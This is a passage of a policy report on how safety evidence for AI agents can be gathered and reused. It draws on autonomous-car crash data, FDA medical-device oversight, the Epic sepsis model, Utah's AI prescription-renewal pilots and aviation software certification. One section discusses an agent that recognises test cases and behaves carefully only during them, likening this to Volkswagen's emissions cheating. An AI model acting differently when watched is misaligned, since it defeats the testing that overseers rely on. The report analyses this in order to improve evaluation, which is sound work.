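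Someone also has to turn the fleet's experience into evidence. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal crash records to 977 incidents by removing duplicates, then read the descriptions to find the real crashes that happened on public roads with the automation in use. That left 736, of which they judged that only 159 might have led a reasonable person to call the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The researchers also could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because Waymo is the only company in the data that published its driverless mileage.

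Failures are even harder to count in an office. A car's sensors usually register a collision, but a payment to the wrong supplier account looks like any other payment until somebody complains. If the hundred hospital groups each check 2% of their invoices, they will check only 40,000 of the 2 million the agent handles each month. That is enough to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 every month, provided the groups share their results and find no errors.

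### How evidence expires

Much of Waymo's mileage comes from older versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and their software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total mileage. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so results from the old version, like results from another city, are only partial evidence about how the new one will perform.

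The effect can be severe for a small firm. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent releases a new model every four months, and each release halves the value of all earlier trials. A firm can then never accumulate more than twice the evidence it collects on one version, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The contractor processes 1,600 invoices in four months, so its evidence can never be worth more than 3,200 trials. Even if its bookkeeper checks every invoice and never finds an error, the contractor cannot show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,070. The hospital group could reach 1 in 53,000 if it did the same. The contractor could avoid the discount by staying with an old version, if the developer still offers it, but would miss the improvements in new ones.

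A good record can also be evidence that the process producing new versions is reliable. Waymo applies approval guidelines to each candidate release before using it on the road, then uses later crash data to test whether the approval process works. If twenty releases in a row have performed as the process predicted, there is some reason to trust the twenty-first before it goes on the road. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on a related idea when it approves plans for future changes to medical devices. But each release adds only one data point, and twenty clean releases still leave an upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next one is bad.

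An agent's setting can change even if the agent stays the same, for instance when a fraudster learns which requests it accepts. A firm that keeps reading a sample of the agent's work can detect a large change quickly, but a small one takes longer. The hospital group reads nearly 400 invoices a month in its one-in-fifty sample. If the error rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the reviewers would go from finding one error every two or three months to finding about four a month. If it rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they would go from one error every two years to one every two or three months. They might then need most of a year to be confident that anything had changed, and the developer would have replaced the model twice by then.

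### When the agent recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent treats a test case as it would treat the same case in ordinary work. That may not hold if it can tell the two apart. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An agent could do something similar without being designed to cheat. If developers reward it during training for careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, it may learn to be careful mainly in those situations.

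Suppose the agent recognises nine out of ten test invoices as tests, perhaps because they carry last year's dates or because the payment system is obviously a copy. In the worst case, the recognised invoices provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. A clean run of 30,000 then counts as 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test invoice, the firm has no statistical evidence about ordinary work, no matter how many more tests it adds.

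The worst case is unlikely for simple questions of skill. An agent that cannot read a credit note will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. Recognizing a test matters more for conduct, such as whether the agent skips a required approval when it has a backlog to clear. For conduct, a few hundred cases drawn secretly from live work may provide better evidence than thousands of staged ones. The hospital group can collect them by reading a random sample of finished payments, as long as nothing in the agent's instructions or records reveals which payments the reviewers will read.

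## What have medical devices taught about approving once and monitoring everywhere?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device once, and any hospital in the country may then buy it. The review of medical software resembles the core verification of an AI agent. Evidence about how the software performs at a particular hospital comes later, if anyone collects it.

### From clearance to recall

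The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer files a 510(k), which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer usually runs clinical trials. By mid-2025, the FDA had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI devices. Most analyse medical images, and nearly all came through the 510(k) route.

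A device can be cleared on evidence from very few sites. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the manufacturer had tested the software only on old records. For 93, the summary did not mention testing at more than one site. Some of those manufacturers may have tested at more sites, but a hospital could not tell from the summary.

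Postmarket surveillance of medical devices relies largely on reports of harm. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

Monitoring works best for failures that people can see. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose, a nurse will probably find out why the patient collapsed. If a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans misses a bleed, the radiologist may catch it or may miss it too, and either way no one has much reason to report the program. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports,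 and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. The other devices may be very safe, but the counts would be similar if users rarely recognised their errors.

When a device turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer usually starts a recall itself, though the FDA can order one. A software recall often consists of a patch or a warning, and the device stays in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined the recall history of 950 AI devices. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they came mainly from devices with no reported clinical validation. Many of these products seem to have been tested partly through use in their first year on the market.

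Software also changes much more often than pacemakers do. A manufacturer ordinarily has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out the tests and pass criteria for each, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without filing again.

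Suppose a program flags broken ribs on X-rays. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it twice a year on new images, as long as each version finds at least as many fractures as the last, with no more false alarms, on 2,000 images kept out of training. By approving the plan, the FDA approves a test procedure, and checking each new version then costs only as much as running the test. The developer of a general office agent would find such a plan harder to write, because it must describe specific changes in advance, and few developers know what their next model will do differently.

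A change plan also does not establish how well any version works once hospitals use it. On 30 September 2025, about 30 years after authorising its first AI device, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well such devices perform in real-world use. It asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, where they get the data, what signs of decline should make them act, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The comment period ran until 1 December.

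### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a widely copied medical model involved software that had never gone through FDA clearance. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, offered customers a model that monitors inpatients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill if treated late. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

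Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This figure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that figure on 27,697 Michigan Medicine patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers compared the scores from before it began with the scores of patients who never had it, and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

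| At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| Stays with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| Stays with an alert and sepsis in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |

About seven alerts in eight were false, and the model missed two-thirds of the cases. Clinicians were already treating most of the cases it did catch.

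Part of the gap probably arose because Epic included antibiotic orders among the model's inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. But a hospital that relied on the published figure would not have known how much the model's performance depended on that tuning.

Michigan is only one health system, and its patients may be unusual. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the model at nine hospitals in a single network, with the same owner and software. Even there, the area under the curve ranged from 0.55, which is nearly useless, to 0.73, which is fairly good.

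A good local result could also quickly become outdated. Wong and colleagues found in a separate study that alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% within weeks of the start of the covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's patients better, but it also gives each hospital a different version, which the hospital must do more to check itself.

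### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that this checking should be the rule. External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere that had no part in training it, as the Michigan researchers did. They say that success at one outside hospital does not show that a model will work at the next, and that no single test covers later changes in patients, equipment or practice. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

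In the cost formula, the proposal makes *v* a recurring cost in every deployment context. Small hospitals would have the most difficulty, because some lack the staff for such tests and all have too few cases for a precise estimate. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would see about 140 cases. If the model caught a third of them, the hospital could conclude after a year only that the true share was probably between 25% and 41%.

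Researchers have rarely measured what local testing costs. At Stanford, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that identify patients who should discuss their wishes for future care, and recorded that it took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $11,500. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) estimated that one health system would spend nearly $220,000 to validate a kidney disease model and connect it to the system's records. The two figures cover different work, since much of the larger one is for integration, but the $50,000 this report assumes for a validation falls between them.

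Many hospitals skip local validation. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test. As the sceptics would predict, the cost of local validation has evidently not stopped the other hospitals from using the models. As a result, many patients are monitored by software that nobody has tested at their hospital.

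*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing the work among laboratories that would test models on behalf of many hospitals. Two of its authors, Shah and Pencina, also signed the call for recurring local validation, and the two proposals are compatible. A laboratory with records from 50 small rural hospitals could estimate how a model would perform at another, and with partial pooling that hospital would then need fewer cases of its own. But the laboratory could not tell whether the night nurses there act on the alerts or have learned to ignore them.

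### Utah's staged release

Utah is trying another way to spread out the checking, starting with full human review and moving to lighter review as results come in. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular state rules for an individual company. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

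The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent laboratory tests and whether the drug is working. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives. Doctronic has since dropped butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, leaving 190.

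Evidence from before the launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its founders, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But treating a sore throat is a different problem from deciding whether a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for six years still needs it. A summary of *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in a medical journal, also calls the evidence limited and notes that no independent evaluation was planned at that point.

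The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for the release. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*), but the signed agreement requires review of all 1,000.

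Accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients overall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the discrepancy. The state originally allowed the whole pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

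The change matters statistically because only five of the 192 original drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included about seven from that class. Seven renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as one in three. If the new groups match the drug list's nine classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued, nine times the original number.

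### What 250 cases can show

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error put the error rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That is a weak guarantee for a service meant to grow, because it would allow up to 120 wrong renewals a month at a volume of 10,000. Another 1,000 renewals without an error in phase two would lower the bound to 0.24%, or 24 a month, but patients would already be taking the drugs when the physician reviewed those cases.

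The Doctronic agreement lists the rate of agreement between physicians and the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum. In a later pilot, Legion Health, which also offers renewals, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Because those thresholds allow some disagreement, meeting them proves less than completing the same number of requests with no disagreements would.

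| Result | Cases | Disagreements | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean first phase | 250 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Legion Health, bare pass on the first 250 | 250 | 4 | 3.7% |
| Legion Health, bare pass on the next 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% |
| Clean run through both phases | 1,250 | 0 | 0.24% |

The sampling in phase three will be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous. A physician who reads a random 50 to 100 of them each month will find a dangerous one about once every 10 to 20 months.

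### When doctors disagree with each other

Doctronic's results were far from flawless, and it is hard to say how serious that is. Fierce Healthcare reports that, in data published in May 2026, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 for renewal, the first physician questioned six or seven of those, and about two remained in doubt after the second review.

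The system also turned away many patients it could have served. Physicians agreed with 69% of its escalations on clinical grounds and called the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more, though the results so far would then be only partial evidence about the retuned system.

The 97% figure somewhat overstates how often physicians agreed with the system. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If a second physician had also read the approved cases and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have backed about 86% of the recommendations. The same system could score 86%, 91% or 97%, depending on which cases each physician reads and whose opinion counts. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians,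 though the state has since started an independent review.

Even a perfectly run review would struggle to detect rare mistakes, because it would compare the system with physicians who sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose two competent physicians disagree about 9% of renewals. A system exactly as good as either of them would then draw about 22 objections in 250 cases, and chance alone could easily make that 18 or 27. If the system also made a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases, it would draw two or three more objections, too few to distinguish from chance. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 9% to 10% would take about 5,200 cases, even if the reviewers knew the physicians' own rate exactly.

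The state has recognised the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of how often they disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says the two rates are about equal in the early data. That is encouraging, but equal rates of disagreement don't establish equal safety. One physician might disagree with another because she prefers a 30-day renewal to a 90-day one, while the AI's errors might include a dangerous combination of drugs.

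Sorting disagreements by seriousness is more informative than counting them. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate its disagreements, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. If reviewers find no dangerous renewal among 250, the rule of three applies again, and the rate of dangerous renewals is probably below 1.2%, even if physicians disagree about many of the others.

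That still depends on whether the reviewers can recognise a dangerous renewal. They judge each one on the information that the AI system has gathered. If a patient forgets to mention that she fainted last month, the system and both physicians may agree on a renewal that all three would have refused with that information. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Dr Alan Smith, who chairs the board, raised this point in May. The same month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The state's slides list stronger records requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

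### The medical board's objection and the newer pilots

Physicians had wider objections. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They wrote that they had learned of the program only after it went live, and that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The ACP, a national association of physicians, likewise argued that a doctor may notice that a patient is getting worse when the patient requests a refill.

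The state declined the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reasoned that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. They also invited the board to go through the data with them. Their argument holds for phase one, but it does not answer the board's concern about what happens when physicians review fewer refills, which is also when the system would start to save them time. The board voted unanimously in May to ratify its letter and now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

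Progress has been slower than Doctronic hoped. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the state.

In October the state added three pilots to the program. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot goes furthest because its system, developed by Nolla Health, diagnoses the condition and chooses the first treatment. The system may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

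The rules for Nolla are stricter than Doctronic's were. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. To advance to weekly review after the fact, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any condition that should make it stop. Later, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event in one patient returns the system to full review for all patients.

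The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription, two reviews cost $10, twice the monthly fee. If one physician audited 10% of prescriptions, the average cost would be 50 cents per prescription. On these assumed figures, Nolla probably loses money while physicians read everything and can make money only once they stop reading everything. This gives it a strong interest in passing the tests, so it matters who does the reviewing. The state says outside auditors and academic organisations will examine the decision logs in these newer pilots.

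Staged release also takes up the regulator's time. An agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, so a good record at Doctronic does not qualify the next applicant. A full proposal is typically 20 to 50 pages long, and outside clinicians have to read it before the state negotiates terms. The state then reviews a monthly report from the company. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

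## Can safety evidence be reused along with the software?

Software was nearly free to copy long before AI agents existed. Companies that build it into aircraft, cars and factories have spent decades trying to reuse the safety evidence along with the program. Aviation has some of the strictest rules, and its records show which parts of the evidence can be reused.

### Certifying software for an aircraft

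The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped, gave wrong results or acted when it should not, and the worst consequence sets the software's level. The same program can therefore need a higher level in one aircraft than in another.

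Each level has its own list of objectives. The counts of objectives below come from RTI, which sells software for avionics. The failure rates, which regulators treat as a guide, come from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
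| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

Several objectives require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it and, at the higher levels, to trace the code back to a requirement. At Level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a payment program with the rule "pay if the bill is under $5,000 and the supplier is known" needs three tests: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the bill is too large, and one in which only the supplier is unknown. A check counts as independent if someone other than the author does it, and that person may be a colleague.

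None of this measures a failure rate. As Littlewood and Strigini argued, anyone who wants to claim a very low rate needs evidence beyond testing, and DO-178C supplies evidence about how developers built the software. Rushby connects the two with a simple bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Perfect software, in this sense, never causes a safety failure however long it runs. Nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1 by assuming the software is imperfect, and typically rely on testing to bring the second below 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely on careful development to make the first very small. Rushby doubts that development alone achieves 1 in a billion. He thinks Level A work may reduce the chance of imperfection to about 1 in 10,000, and heavy testing of whole aircraft may contribute the rest.

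When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. Software had failed in lesser incidents, and essentially all of those failures came from wrong requirements rather than wrong code. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit that pattern. The software met its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

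The FAA approves complete aircraft or engines and does not certify a program by itself, because many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions. In one incident Rushby cites, false signals about the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, made the slats on the front of the wings retract during take-off.

### What the certificate costs

Full Level A certification of a complex system costs more than $25 million and typically takes at least five years, according to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a tool that searches code for errors. The survey reports that each developer produces 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line. That price seems to fit only the faster developers. If a developer costs $1,200 a day, each line costs $100 at 12 lines a day but $400 at three.

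Estimates of how much more DO-178C software costs than good commercial software differ widely. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts the increase at 15% for Level D and says Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D, which would make Level C about 55% more expensive than commercial software. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) cites an increase that can exceed 150% for Level C. Hilderman's firm sells certification advice, so it has a reason to present the standard as affordable. He also considers the steps above Level C small, whereas older industry figures of 15 to 40 lines a day for Level C imply that Level A work goes three to five times slower. That gap may be partly because Level A programs are harder to write.

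Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification cost more than the product for the first time at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, because of the hurdles to approval in several countries and the growing connections between cockpit systems.

Practitioners value some parts of the process more than others. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 300 people who worked under the previous version of the standard. Of those with Level A experience, about three-quarters called the cost of testing every condition substantial or nearly prohibitive, and 71% said that this testing never or rarely found errors, though 21 respondents had found safety-critical errors that way. By contrast, 87% thought the traceability requirement valuable. Companies with many approvals also reported lower quality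 assurance costs than those with few, probably because they spread the same staff and procedures over more projects.

A $25 million certification cost comes to $25,000 per aircraft when it is spread over 1,000 identical aircraft. But the total risk grows with the size of the fleet, as it does with the number of copies of an agent. Rushby explains the one-in-a-billion target with an example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and each occurs once in a billion hours, about one catastrophic failure would be expected over the fleet's lifetime. At the same rates, about 50 would be expected in a fleet of 5,000. Modern aircraft types have production runs in the thousands, though their safety record is better than these rates imply.

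### Carrying evidence from one aircraft to the next

A business jet and an airliner may use the same operating system in their onboard computers. Until 2004, the system's developer had no standard procedure for transferring accepted evidence directly from one company's project to another's. The FAA then issued advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which is still active. An FAA engineer called it "a first in avionics" in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), but companies were still weighing the cost of the new method against uncertain savings.

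Under the circular, the component's developer claims full, partial or no credit for each objective. For every claim, the developer records the evidence, the assumptions behind it and the work left for the customer. The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after a first customer has used the component in a successful certification project. The developer can then show the letter to later customers.

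The component's requirements, code reviews and many of its test results carry over. If the component is unchanged, stays within the limits in the letter and raises no safety concern, the FAA does not need to review its development records again. The new user still has to confirm each assumption, such as which compiler turned the source code into a running program. It must test the component with its own hardware and other software, measure timing and memory use, and do any bench, ground and flight tests that the installation needs. It also has to review the component's known faults and service record. The letter does not count as approval in any other project.

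The first customer probably pays extra to qualify the component for reuse, and every later one pays for its own integration. Suppose the full evidence costs $1 million and 30% of the work must be repeated for each new aircraft type. Ten types would cost $10 million without reuse and $3.7 million with it. Each new type adds $300,000 no matter how many already share the component, just as each new workplace adds a cost of *v* for an AI agent.

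Any change to the component voids the letter. The developer must then analyse what the change affects and go through acceptance again as part of another project. Customers must also report faults to the developer and the regulator, and the developer must keep a list of everyone who bought the component. If a regulator orders a safety correction to one system that contains it, the component may lose its reusable status.

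Developers have to plan for reuse from the start. Dmitriev and colleagues note that when nobody has recorded how requirements relate to the code, redoing the work can be easier than reconstructing the links. Some evidence about a company's methods can also carry over, even to a new program. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets conditions for relying on existing development processes, including that they have already produced certified software of at least the same level.

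### Assumed cars and service records

A chip maker that sells a microcontroller to twenty car makers cannot design it around any one car. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets the chip maker develop it as a "safety element out of context", which means a part designed for an assumed vehicle. The chip maker might assume that the chip will control brakes, that it must meet the strictest of the standard's four safety levels, and that a separate circuit will cut the power if the chip stops responding. It develops and tests the chip against those assumptions and lists them in a safety manual.

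Every buyer can reuse the evidence that the chip meets the assumed requirements, but each car maker has to show that its own car matches the assumptions. If the car has no circuit to cut the power, the car maker must add one, or the two companies must assess the effect of the difference and perhaps change the chip. The chip maker pays for the shared evidence and recovers the money through the chip's price, while each car maker pays to check its car against the assumptions and test the finished system. Unlike an FAA letter, this arrangement lets the chip maker finish its share of the work before it has a customer.

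IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems in industry, also lets a supplier argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has operated without dangerous failures. The service record counts only for the specific configuration that produced it. The supplier has to show that the earlier conditions were the same as the new ones or close enough, that users would have noticed and reported dangerous failures, and that the record is long enough. Any differences need further analysis or testing.

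For equipment in continuous use, the lowest of the standard's four safety levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the third level allows fewer than one in 10 million. By the rule of three, a supplier relying on the operating record alone would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest level and 30 million for the third. A thousand machines running day and night would take about three and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Earlier customers bear much of the burden, because they used the equipment before anyone had shown it was safe.

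### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

Both rockets had inertial reference systems, which measured their movements and orientation. Before launch, software aligned each system with north and with the direction of gravity. On Ariane 4, this alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept the software the same on both rockets.

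The alignment software calculated a value related to horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for this conversion. They protected four and left this one and two others unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

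About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the value became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, followed less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up under the force of the air, and self-destructed as designed.

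The reused software relied on the value fitting into 16 bits, which was true for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's. The source code contained no direct explanation of why the conversion was unprotected. The companies and agencies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test for it. In tests of the whole flight control system, engineers replaced the real units with simulated ones, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified. After the accident, a simulation with the actual software and flight path reproduced the failure.

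More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have exposed the error, because the value could not get that high on its flight path. In partial pooling terms, an Ariane 4 flight had weight *w* = 0 as evidence about this failure, even if it was good evidence about many others.

The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers look for implicit assumptions in the software, state every restriction on the equipment's use, and test with realistic flight data. The FAA's lists of assumptions serve the same purpose. Such a list helps only if its author includes the assumption that matters. The Ariane engineers had considered the assumption that mattered in their case, but it was then lost in a large body of documents.

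### What a trained model lacks

An agent developer could apply DO-178C to the invoice agent and learn little about how it handles invoices. The program that runs a model is mostly repeated arithmetic with few branches, so a handful of bills might exercise nearly every line. How the agent handles a credit note depends on billions of weights. No engineer wrote a requirement for each weight, and nobody can identify the ones that make the agent subtract a credit instead of paying it. DO-178C also has rules for data files that affect a program's behaviour, and Hilderman notes that developers must review, trace and test all that data. They can do this for a table of fuel limits, but not for a trained network.

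In Rushby's bound, the chance that a trained model is imperfect is therefore 1 or close to it. Like the nuclear regulators, the developer has to rely entirely on tests, which cannot realistically show that a model meets a target like aviation's one in a billion.

A simple monitor can reduce the risk. Rushby describes a separate program that checks a few safety properties and blocks the main system when it breaks them. The hospital group's monitor could hold any payment to a bank account the supplier has not used before until a person confirms it. Suppose the agent tries to pay a fraudster's new account once in 1,000 invoices, and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a flaw. The combined risk is then at most about one in a million per invoice, provided that the person who confirms payments is not fooled. The monitor will also hold payments to some honest suppliers who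 have changed banks, and someone has to review those.

Such a monitor is ordinary software, with written requirements and traceable code, and AI systems that write proofs about software may make the monitor cheaper to verify. The hospital group could keep it and most of its evidence when the agent's developer releases a new model. But the monitor can enforce only what can be written as a rule, and the contractor's agent could not use a simple rule to decide whether a subcontractor has finished a roof.

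The developer could also borrow the practice of listing assumptions. A data sheet for the invoice agent might give the model version, the languages and types of bill in its tests, the tools and permissions it had, and its known faults. The contractor would see that nobody had tested stage payments, and could spend its money on testing them. Hidden assumptions would be harder to list. If the agent has learned to identify suppliers partly by where the logo appears on the page, its developer may not know until a supplier redesigns its bills.

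### Standards for machine learning and agents

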